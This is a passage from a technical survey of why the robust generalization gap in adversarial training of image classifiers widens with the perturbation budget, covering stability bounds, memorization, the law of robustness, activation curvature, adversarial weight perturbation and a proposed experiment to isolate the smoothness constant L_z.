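C depends on the size of the weights, how steep the loss and activation functions are, and logarithms of the dimension and the network's width. At ε = 0 the bound becomes the one for ordinary training. The bound applies to ReLU networks, does not depend on the number of training steps and does not require the gradient to be smooth.

The proof replaces the infinite set of possible weight matrices with a finite one. For every matrix in the original set, some matrix in the finite set gives nearly the same output on all inputs within the budget, so the approximation holds for whichever input the attack finds. The proof then compares two networks using the same fact as the first inequality in the lemma on approximate smoothness. Their adversarial losses differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at one of the two networks' worst inputs.

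Yin and colleagues had earlier proved that the complexity of attacked networks is at least a constant times ε√(d/n) when only the product of the layers' spectral norms is bounded. The new bound is consistent with this result because it also contains ε√d.

For photographs, however, the ε√d term is small. A CIFAR-10 image in which every colour value is 1/2 has a length of 27.7, and ε√d at a budget of 8/255 is 1.74. Raising the budget from 0 to 8/255 therefore increases X + ε√d by only about 6 percent. (Subtracting the average image first would shorten the inputs and make the increase somewhat larger.) In the ResNet-18 experiments of Yamada and colleagues, the gap in accuracy more than doubled over the same range.

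This bound can explain the growth only if most of the growth comes from C, which could increase if networks trained at larger budgets end up with larger weights or smaller margins. Xiao, Sun and colleagues conclude that robust and standard generalization have nearly the same complexity. That is fair for fixed limits on the weights, but it doesn't explain why the measured gaps differ so much.

### Memorizing the training images

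A classifier can have perfect robust training accuracy and still be easy to attack on new images. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, build one from an ordinary classifier that is accurate but not robust. If an input lies within ε of a training image, the new classifier returns that image's label. Otherwise it returns the ordinary classifier's label. The training labels never conflict as long as images from different classes are more than 2ε apart.

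This classifier has zero robust training error and low clean test error, but on attacked test images it is about as vulnerable as the ordinary classifier it copies. Its robust generalization gap is therefore roughly the ordinary classifier's robust test error, which can only increase with ε.

A ReLU network can approximate this classifier with about nd extra parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, because it stores the d values of each of the n training images. For CIFAR-10, this is about 154 million parameters, compared with about 11 million in ResNet-18. This count comes from one particular construction, so smaller networks may also be able to memorize the data.

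Robustness on new images can require a far larger network. Li and Li prove that for some data distributions, robust test error stays above a fixed level unless the number of parameters grows exponentially with d. This holds even though the classes are well separated and a modest network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly. But the theorem covers only worst-case distributions, which classifiers don't face in practice. Adversarially trained networks also do more than memorize their training images. At its best epoch, the main CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues classified more than half of the attacked test images correctly.

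Li and Li trained 34-layer networks of four widths on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust training accuracy rose from 64.2 percent at the standard width to 79.8 percent at twice that width, 97.4 percent at five times and 99.6 percent at ten times. They report that the gap stayed large at first as the networks grew, then gradually narrowed. The narrowing supports the view that robustness requires capacity and counts against the idea that extra capacity only serves memorization.

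### How training can lead to memorization

Li and Li also analyse training in a toy model. Each input consists of several patches. One contains a signal of strength α that indicates the class, and the others contain random noise. The attack can change only the signal, and its budget is just under α, so attacked training inputs have almost no signal left.

A two-layer network first learns part of the signal, then nearly stops learning it because the attack removes most of the signal's effect on the training loss. The network lowers the loss further by memorizing the noise in each training input, which the attack cannot change. It becomes accurate on clean test inputs, but its robust test error is roughly 50 percent or higher. In this setting, a larger budget leaves less signal to learn from, so memorization becomes relatively more useful.

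In a simulation with 20 training inputs, the network reached 100 percent robust training accuracy, 98.5 percent clean test accuracy and 17.5 percent robust test accuracy. But the budget equaled the signal strength, so the attacker could erase the signal completely. No classifier could exceed 50 percent robust test accuracy, so much of the measured gap was unavoidable.

### The law of robustness

As More and colleagues summarize Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, fitting noisy labels with a function that changes slowly with its input takes far more than nd parameters under certain conditions on the data. For CIFAR-10, nd is again 154 million. A later version by Wu and colleagues covers all distributions with bounded inputs. It requires a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), but n^(1/d) is only 1.0035 for CIFAR-10, so the requirement barely depends on the amount of data.

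More and colleagues connect the law to the robust generalization gap for the squared loss and L2 budgets. Let σ² now be the variance of the noise in the labels, R₀ the clean training loss, and K_f the Lipschitz constant of the classifier's output in the input. They prove:

robust generalization gap ≥ σ² − (√R₀ + K_f ε)²

No classifier can have an expected test loss below the noise variance, and an attack can only raise the loss. On the training set, an attack can change each output by at most K_f ε. If a classifier fits the noise and K_f ε is small, its training loss stays low even under attack, so it must have a robust generalization gap.

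This is a lower bound on the gap itself, which the stability-based explanation lacks, but the bound falls as the budget grows. With σ² = 0.04, R₀ = 0 and K_f = 1, it is 0.04 at zero budget, 0.03 at a budget of 0.1 and zero at 0.2. It therefore explains why fitting noisy labels produces a gap, but not why the gap widens with ε.

### Distances between classes

If two images from different classes are within 2ε of each other, some altered image is within ε of both, so every classifier must get at least one of them wrong under attack. Larger budgets could therefore, in principle, make robust classification impossible.

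The usual budgets seem too small for the perturbation regions of different classes to overlap. Li and Li cite Yang et al. (2020) as evidence that the classes in real image data are more than 2ε apart. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 2ε is 16/255, or about 6 percent of the range of a colour value. Two images are within 2ε of each other in the L-infinity norm only if none of their 3,072 colour values differs by more than that, which is unlikely for two unrelated photographs.

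Li and Li's widest CIFAR-10 network classified 99.6 percent of attacked training images correctly at 8/255, and their largest MNIST network classified 99.5 percent correctly at 0.3. If PGD found the worst perturbations, close pairs of training images from different classes must be rare or involve only a few images. This is weaker evidence than measuring the distances, because both images in a pair could be perturbed into the same image without PGD finding it.

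Separation is also defined by the dataset's labels. An attack can change what people see in an image without bringing it near any training image of another class. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests this happens for about one attacked image in ten. Even if a robust classifier exists, 50,000 images may not be enough to find it.

### When adversarial training raises robust error

With too little data, adversarial training can be worse than ordinary training even against the attack used in training. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than dimensions. The first coordinate of each input is yr/2, where y is the label (±1) and r is the distance between the two classes along that coordinate. The other coordinates are Gaussian noise. The attack can change only the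 first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the sign of that coordinate still gives the true label.

Training finds the weights with the largest worst-case margin on the training set. Let γ be the training-set margin that the noise coordinates alone can provide. The weight on the signal is proportional to r/2 − ε, and the total weight on the noise is proportional to γ. A larger training budget makes the signal less useful but leaves the noise as useful as before, so the classifier relies more on noise. Robust test error strictly increases with the training budget at every test budget.

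For 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, with r = 12 and unit-variance noise, γ is about 4.4. When the training and test budgets are equal, robust test error is about 2 percent at a budget of 3, 18 percent at 4 and 41 percent at 5. Robust training error is zero at all three budgets, so the robust generalization gap equals the robust test error. At a test budget of 4.5, adversarial training gives an error of about 31 percent and ordinary training about 2 percent.

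Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect using an attack that changes the lighting in photographs of birds. Adversarial training increased robust error when the training set was small and reduced it when the set was large. Their theorem also covers small L1 attacks, but not L-infinity attacks, which spread changes over all coordinates. In the L-infinity experiments of Schmidt and colleagues, training at the largest budget usually helped.

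### More data and the loss on clean inputs

Two related papers that seem to suggest extra data can make generalization worse both measure performance without an attack. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study the difference in clean test loss between a robust and a standard classifier. For Gaussian data and a linear loss, adding data makes this difference grow and then shrink if ε is below the signal in every coordinate, but keep growing if ε is above the signal in every coordinate.

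Adversarial training gives a coordinate nonzero weight only if its average over the training set, after multiplying by the labels, exceeds ε in absolute value. With few examples, this average is noisy and often exceeds ε by chance, but it approaches the true signal as the number of examples grows. If that signal is weaker than ε, the robust classifier learns to ignore the coordinate, while the standard classifier learns to use it more reliably.

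*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi) measured the clean test loss of the robust classifier alone. For weak attacks, more data always lowered this loss. With more data, the loss fell, rose and fell again for medium attacks, and eventually rose and kept rising for strong ones. A classifier that correctly ignores weak coordinates does worse on clean inputs but can still do better under attack. Neither paper shows that extra data widens the robust generalization gap.

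### Benign overfitting

A network can also fit its attacked training data perfectly and still do almost as well as possible on new data, which statisticians call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) proves that this can occur in two-layer networks when the dimension is far larger than the number of training examples. The inputs are again a signal μ or −μ plus noise, and a small fraction β of the labels is wrong.

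The trained network fits every attacked training example, including those with wrong labels. Its robust test error stays close to β as long as the L2 budget is below a constant times ‖μ‖²√(n/d), so the gap is about β at every such budget, including zero. The gap does not widen however long training continues, whereas the stability bound for convex losses grows with every step.

The bound on robust test error rises as the budget approaches its limit. This limit grows in proportion to √n, so doubling the budget requires four times as much data. In the Gaussian model above, an L2 budget of ε√d covers all L-infinity perturbations up to ε. With that budget, the condition becomes n ≥ constant × ε²√d, the same rate that Schmidt and colleagues found.

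In simulations with 100 training examples and 10 percent wrong labels, all networks reached 100 percent robust training accuracy, and robust test error approached 10 percent. This error was higher for larger budgets, higher dimensions and weaker signals. A network can therefore fit the attacked training data perfectly without having a large gap. The size of the gap seems to depend on how the budget compares with the signal and the amount of data.

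### Extra data and current robust accuracy

Extra images narrow the gap on CIFAR-10 but do not close it. In the ME-SGD experiments described above, extra data raised the robust test accuracy of ordinary SGD by just over 7.5 points with either training loss. A larger training set is normally no easier to fit, so robust training accuracy probably did not rise. If it did not, the gap narrowed by at least as much.

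In more recent results, robust accuracy still falls sharply as the budget grows. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a fast method that uses single-step attacks. Robust test accuracy under AutoAttack was 76.14 percent at a budget of 2/255, 62.12 percent at 4/255, 42.43 percent at 8/255 and 25.89 percent at 10/255. With the standard fast gradient sign method, robust accuracy fell to zero at 8/255, although clean accuracy was 84.89 percent. The fast method gives up some robustness for speed, so these are not the best results achieved. The drop in accuracy also reflects both the harder test at larger budgets and any change in the generalization gap.

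The measured gap also depends on the choice of attack. At 8/255, the same network scored 51.31 percent against a 50-step PGD attack, almost nine points more than against AutoAttack. Measuring training accuracy with PGD and test accuracy with AutoAttack would therefore overstate the gap.

Scaling studies outside this setting suggest that model size and data selection matter as well as the amount of data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks included geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of style, with no limit on ε. On average, ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points. Larger models tended to have larger training sets,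 which makes the two effects hard to separate. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets were more robust than others trained on far more images.

For text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much compute adversarial training needs to reduce an attack's success rate to 10 percent. For spam classifiers, this compute grew with model size to the power 0.60, but fell as a share of the original training compute, from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. Training against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens did not reach the target at any model size. Neither study measures a robust generalization gap, and text attacks have no direct counterpart to an L-infinity budget.

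On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy improves with both network size and the amount of synthetic training data. Zimmerli and colleagues describe earlier scaling work by Bartoldson and colleagues in which this trend levels off near 90 percent, partly because some attacked images would also fool people. Ordinary SGD with extra data reached about 30 points less than that, so most of the remaining robust test error at 8/255 is not due to such images.

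## Whether smoother models have smaller gaps

If L_z and H_z multiply the effect of ε, lowering them at a fixed budget should narrow the robust generalization gap. Several methods produce smoother networks with smaller gaps, but the experiments below neither measure L_z nor change it alone. Much of the narrowing also comes from networks fitting their attacked training images less well, which shrinks the gap without making them more robust.

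### Activation functions

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) came closest to a direct test in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 200 epochs, changing only the activation function. They ranked smooth activation functions by peak curvature, the largest value of the second derivative. LiSHT, x tanh(x), had the highest, followed by GeLU, Mish and SiLU, which is xσ(x). They also tried xσ(βx), which has a peak curvature of β/2, and LeakyReLU, which outputs x for positive inputs and kx for negative ones. LeakyReLU has no second derivative at zero, so they used the jump in its slope, |1 − k|, instead.

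The table lists the results at the end of training, sorted by robust training accuracy. Accuracies are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Activation | Peak curvature or slope jump | Robust training | Robust test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xσ(x/2) | 0.25 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 1.8 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.5 | jump of 0.5 | 52.7 | 48.7 | 4.0 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 7.2 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 7.8 |
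| LeakyReLU, k = 0.3 | jump of 0.7 | 63.1 | 49.6 | 13.4 |
| GeLU | 0.80 | 65.5 | 49.3 | 16.1 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.2 | jump of 0.8 | 69.6 | 49.3 | 20.3 |
| xσ(2x) | 1 | 69.7 | 49.6 | 20.1 |
| ReLU | jump of 1 | 82.5 | 49.3 | 33.2 |
| xσ(4x) | 2 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 33.1 |
| LeakyReLU, k = −0.2 | jump of 1.2 | 85.9 | 48.2 | 37.7 |
| xσ(10x) | 5 | 89.2 | 50.6 | 38.6 |
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3 | 47.2 | 45.1 |

Lower curvature clearly goes with a smaller gap, but almost all of the difference comes from lower robust training accuracy. Replacing ReLU with SiLU narrows the gap by 26.0 points because robust training accuracy falls by 26.3 points while robust test accuracy falls by only 0.3. On CIFAR-100 the same replacement narrows the gap by 47.5 points, of which 5.5 come from higher robust test accuracy. That gain disappears with early stopping, since the two networks reach 25.9 and 25.8 percent at their best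 epochs.

In these experiments, robust training accuracy predicts the gap much better than smoothness does. LeakyReLU with k = 0.2 and the smooth function xσ(2x) differ by 0.01 points in robust training accuracy and by about a quarter of a point in the gap. ReLU and xσ(4x), which is also smooth, match closely too. The gaps are similar within each pair even though, for bounded weights, L_z can be finite only with the smooth function.

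This doesn't refute the stability-based explanation, because a more stable training algorithm adapts less to individual examples and so should fit the training set less well. But almost any strong regularizer has the same effect, so the results give no particular support to L_z.

Curvature also doesn't fully predict the gap. LiSHT and xσ(4x) have the same peak curvature, but their gaps differ by 12 points. As β grows, xσ(βx) approaches ReLU and its peak curvature increases without limit, yet ReLU has a smaller gap than xσ(10x). The total change in slope may matter more than how abruptly the slope changes. LiSHT's slope goes from about −1 for large negative inputs to about 1 for large positive ones, twice the change for ReLU.

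### Which constants an activation function changes

A network with one hidden layer and a single output shows where the activation function φ enters. Let the output be f = Σ a_j φ(w_j·x). Its gradient with respect to w_j is a_j φ′(w_j·x) x, and the derivative of that gradient with respect to the image is:

a_j [φ′(w_j·x) I + φ″(w_j·x) x w_jᵀ]

This is the network's counterpart of the mixed derivative behind L_z. Lower curvature shrinks the second term but not the first. The second derivative φ″ also appears in the Hessians of f with respect to the image and with respect to the parameters, and φ‴ appears in H_z. Changing the activation function therefore changes all four kinds of smoothness together.

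Rescaling the weights can also undo a change to β in the activation xσ(βx). Since xσ(βx) equals SiLU(βx)/β, a network that uses xσ(10x) can compute exactly the same function as a SiLU network with rescaled weights. So the activation function alone does not determine how smooth the trained network is, but it does affect which networks training is likely to reach with a given initialization, learning rate and weight decay.

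Singla and colleagues measured curvature in the input and found that, on test images, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was higher in networks with more sharply curved activations. They argue that lower input curvature makes a network more robust, because an attack needs a larger perturbation to change the predicted class. This argument holds only if the gradient and the margin stay the same. Robust test accuracy also hardly varied between most of their networks.

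The advantage of SiLU also depends on width. In 28-layer networks, SiLU with a width factor of 4 did as well as ReLU with a width factor of 15. But at large widths, ReLU networks reached the same final test error as the best SiLU networks.

### Limiting sensitivity to the input

Other methods aim to reduce K, the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the image, or the loss's curvature with respect to the image. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) penalize the average and largest size of the loss's gradient with respect to the image. They point out that adversarial training already does something similar, because a small attack raises the loss by about ε times the size of this gradient.

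Training on the attacked images therefore penalizes the image gradient in proportion to ε. If the penalty works, networks trained at larger budgets should be less sensitive to the image, at least on their training sets. But their gaps are wider, so K is a poor candidate for the constant that amplifies ε. Finlay and colleagues' generalization proof doesn't depend on the number of layers, but the amount of data it requires grows very quickly with the input dimension.

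Architectures that limit this sensitivity by design provide a cleaner test. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that two networks whose outputs can never change more than their inputs do (a Lipschitz constant of at most 1), one convolutional and one fully connected, could fit CIFAR-10 robustly after 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. The fully connected network had almost perfect certified training accuracy for perturbations of size 1, meaning that for almost every training image, a proof showed that no perturbation of that size could cause a misclassification. Certified test accuracy was much lower at every perturbation size. Since the figures are certified, a weak attack cannot explain the difference, and a low Lipschitz constant in the input evidently does not close the gap.

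Penalties on input curvature, or on how far the loss departs from linear near each image, constrain the second derivative of the loss with respect to the image. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, describe such methods as faster than adversarial training but only comparable in robustness. Comparable test accuracy does not show whether the gap changed. These penalties also do not target L_z, because the parameter gradient can vary quickly across images even when the image gradient varies slowly.

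Smoothing can also take place after training. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks in a limit where training behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. Its method evaluates the trained network on copies of each test input with added Gaussian noise, discards extreme values, and combines the remaining results. This kept adversarial risk stable on one-dimensional data, even after nearly a million training steps, but performed poorly on high-dimensional and real data. The method acts only on the finished network, so it could not have reduced L_z during training.

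### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) makes the loss flatter in the parameters. Each training step works as follows.

1. Attack the images in the batch.
2. Move the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the batch's adversarial loss, by at most a fixed fraction of the size of each layer's weights.
3. Compute the training gradient at the perturbed parameters.
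4. Return to the original parameters and apply the update there.

To a first approximation, AWP penalizes the slope of the loss in the parameters, a local version of L, and then its curvature, a local version of L_θ. It does not target L_z or H_z. The stability bound for convex losses multiplies ε by both L and L_z, so if AWP did act through that bound, it could do so by reducing L while L_z stayed the same.

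Wu, Xia and Wang trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Perturbing each layer by up to 1 percent raised robust test accuracy at the last epoch from 44.44 to 54.73 percent. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 20.82 to 30.28 percent, and on SVHN from 44.49 to 55.87 percent. These are improvements on test images, unlike most of the narrowing in the activation experiments.

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from preventing robust overfitting. At the best epoch, AWP with weight perturbations of up to 0.5 percent raised robust test accuracy from 52.79 to 55.39 percent. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also attributes AWP's benefit mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, and finds that large weight perturbations lower the best robust accuracy. In Wu, Xia and Wang's experiments, a weight perturbation of 2 percent gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but robust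 accuracy fell on both training and test images.

Flatness and the gap were closely related across training methods and during training, but flatness did not guarantee a better network. Random perturbations as large as the weights made the loss about as flat along random directions as AWP did with perturbations 0.5 percent the size of the weights. The random perturbations also made the training set so hard to fit that test accuracy fell.

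The theoretical argument for AWP uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives an upper limit on the average test loss of a network with random noise in its parameters. This argument is much weaker than the experimental evidence. For a network with 11 million parameters, Gaussian noise as small as a 0.5 percent perturbation would make the complexity term in the bound several thousand, while the loss being bounded is at most 1.

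### Early stopping and averaging

Early stopping does not directly change any of the constants. It ends training before the loss becomes sharply curved in the parameters and before the network has fitted most of the attacked training images. In experiments by Wu, Xia and Wang, the gap was about 7 points at the stopping point and 40 at the end of training. Higher robust test accuracy accounts for about 8 of the 33 points of difference. The rest comes from lower robust training accuracy, which was about 60 percent at the stopping point and 84 percent at the end.

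A smoothing method can therefore look better than it is when compared with the final model from ordinary training. With early stopping, the standard method tested by Rice and colleagues had a robust test error of 42.3 percent on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 43.4 percent reported for TRADES.

In linear classification, regularization can narrow the gap without lowering training accuracy. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) reports that test performance worsened substantially as the penalty on squared weights shrank well past the point where robust training accuracy reached 100 percent. Early stopping helped similarly. The penalty shortens the weight vector, which lowers the bound on L_z for logistic regression. But rescaling a linear classifier's weights never changes the sign of a margin, so it cannot change accuracy. The benefit must come from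 a change in the weight vector's direction.

*Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, describes earlier work by Tianlong Chen and colleagues that combined two kinds of smoothing. Training partly on another network's predictions smoothed the outputs, and averaging the parameters along the training path smoothed the weights. The first changes the training targets and the second can lead to a region of lower curvature in the parameters, but neither is aimed at L_z.

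Zhang, Gao and colleagues use a network with averaged parameters as a teacher and penalize differences between its predictions on clean images and the trained network's predictions on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised robust accuracy by 4 points against a ten-step PGD attack and by 3.79 points against AutoAttack. They report that the gap fell by 24.64 percent, which could mean percentage points or a share of the original gap. If it means percentage points, about 20 of them came from lower robust accuracy on the training set. If it means a share, and the original gap was 33 to 41 points, as is typical for this network, lower training accuracy still accounts for about half of the reduction or more.

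### Learning rate, gradient noise and curvature

Xu and Zhang follow curvature through training and try to explain robust overfitting with it. They model SGD near a given set of parameters as a noisy process on a quadratic loss. Along one direction in parameter space, let λ be the curvature of the loss, c the variance of the gradient noise from using small batches, and v the resulting variance of the parameters. With learning rate α and momentum κ, the parameters settle into a steady spread for which:

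λv = αc / [(1 − κ)(2 − αλ/(1 + κ))]

The steady state exists only if the curvature λ is below 2(1 + κ)/α, where κ is the momentum and α is the learning rate. At the usual momentum of 0.9, this limit is 38 for a learning rate of 0.1, 380 for 0.01 and 3,800 for 0.001. A large learning rate therefore confines training to regions of low curvature, and each cut in the learning rate lets training move into sharper ones.

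The product λv enters their PAC-Bayes bound on test loss. In their account, cutting the learning rate first shrinks λv, and robust test error falls. Training then continues into sharper regions, where λ and c both grow, and test error rises again. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 follow this order. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvature rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about doubled, but in ordinary training both fell almost to zero after the second cut. AWP kept both from growing as much, but its training loss stayed high, which suggests that its gap is smaller partly because it fits the training data less well.

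The direction of these changes fits the account better than their size. λ cancels out of the formula when it is well below its limit, leaving λv ≈ 5αc. More generally, with a learning rate ten times smaller, four times the curvature and twice the noise, λv at epoch 150 is less than a fifth of its value before the cut. Yet the gap was small before the cut and large at epoch 150. The increase in λv may help explain why test error rises within a stage of training, but it cannot explain why the gap is so much larger than before the cut.

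Xu and Zhang also trained at 2/255, 4/255 and 12/255. The leading curvature, gradient noise and robust test loss all increased with the budget. This agrees with earlier measurements by Liu and colleagues and by Yamada and colleagues, but has the same limitation, since the budget also changes the difficulty of the task.

Curvature followed similar paths with batches of 64, 128 and 256 images, but gradient noise differed greatly. Robust test performance deteriorated more with larger batches. If the number of epochs and the learning rate are fixed, larger batches mean fewer steps, so the stability bound for convex losses would be lower. This is another case where the bound doesn't predict which network overfits more.

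### The mixed derivative during training

The quantity most relevant to L_z appears in a derivation by Xu and Zhang but not in their measurements. If the loss depends on the image through a single output f, its mixed derivative in the parameters and the image is:

M = l″(∇_θ f)(∇_x f)ᵀ + l′ ∇_θ∇_x f

where l′ and l″ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to f. They argue that l′ approaches zero when the network fits an example well, so that only the first term matters. For cross-entropy, however, l″ approaches zero at the same rate, so neither term is negligible next to the other.

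Both terms shrink as the fit improves, unless the gradients of f grow enough to compensate. Local L_z on the training images may therefore fall while the gap widens. For the same reason, the low-curvature networks of Singla and colleagues may not have had a lower L_z on those images. The SiLU network misclassified 44 percent of its attacked training images, compared with 18 percent for the ReLU network. The SiLU network's larger remaining losses could have outweighed its smaller φ″.

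### An experiment to isolate L_z

A decisive experiment would have to measure L_z at several perturbation budgets and then change L_z in networks that fit their training sets equally well.

1. Train networks with a smooth activation function at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. Train them in pairs with the same starting point and batch order, but with a few training images replaced in one of each pair.
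2. At regular intervals, estimate the local L_z on shared training images by power iteration. Also attack each image using both networks of a pair, and measure how much the training gradient of one network differs between the two attacked copies. This is the difference that 2εL_z bounds in the stability proof.
3. Repeat the runs with a penalty on the change in the training gradient between each image and its attacked copy. As a control, train other networks with ordinary weight decay.
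4. Compare the gaps of networks with the same robust training loss, whatever epoch they reach it in.

Matching the loss is better than matching accuracy, because rescaling a network's outputs can change L_z without changing any predicted label. One would also have to record K and the curvature in the parameters, since the penalty would probably affect them too. If they changed as much as L_z did, one would need further runs with penalties on those quantities.

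The smoothness account multiplies ε by L_z in the budget term. If the penalty halved L_z, a network trained at 8/255 would therefore have the same budget term as an unpenalized one at 4/255, and roughly the same gap if that term controls the gap. SVHN would be a good dataset for testing this because its gap nearly doubled between these two budgets in the ResNet-18 results of Yamada and colleagues, a large enough difference to detect. The CIFAR-10 gap barely changed, so random variation between runs could easily hide the effect there. Those networks did not fit their training sets equally well, so the figures indicate only the size of effect to look for.

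If halving L_z left the gap unchanged at equal training loss, L_z would not be what widens the gap in these networks. If the gap narrowed more than in the weight-decay controls, the explanation would have the direct support it now lacks. The pairs would also test the intermediate step. If they stayed closer together under the penalty but the gap remained wide, the penalty would have improved stability but not generalization.

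The measurements would not take much computation. Twenty rounds of power iteration on 1,000 images take about as much as computing 120,000 gradients, if each of the two products per round takes about as much computation as three gradients. One epoch of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack takes about 550,000 gradients. The penalty would take more computation than the measurements, because every training step would have to differentiate through a gradient.
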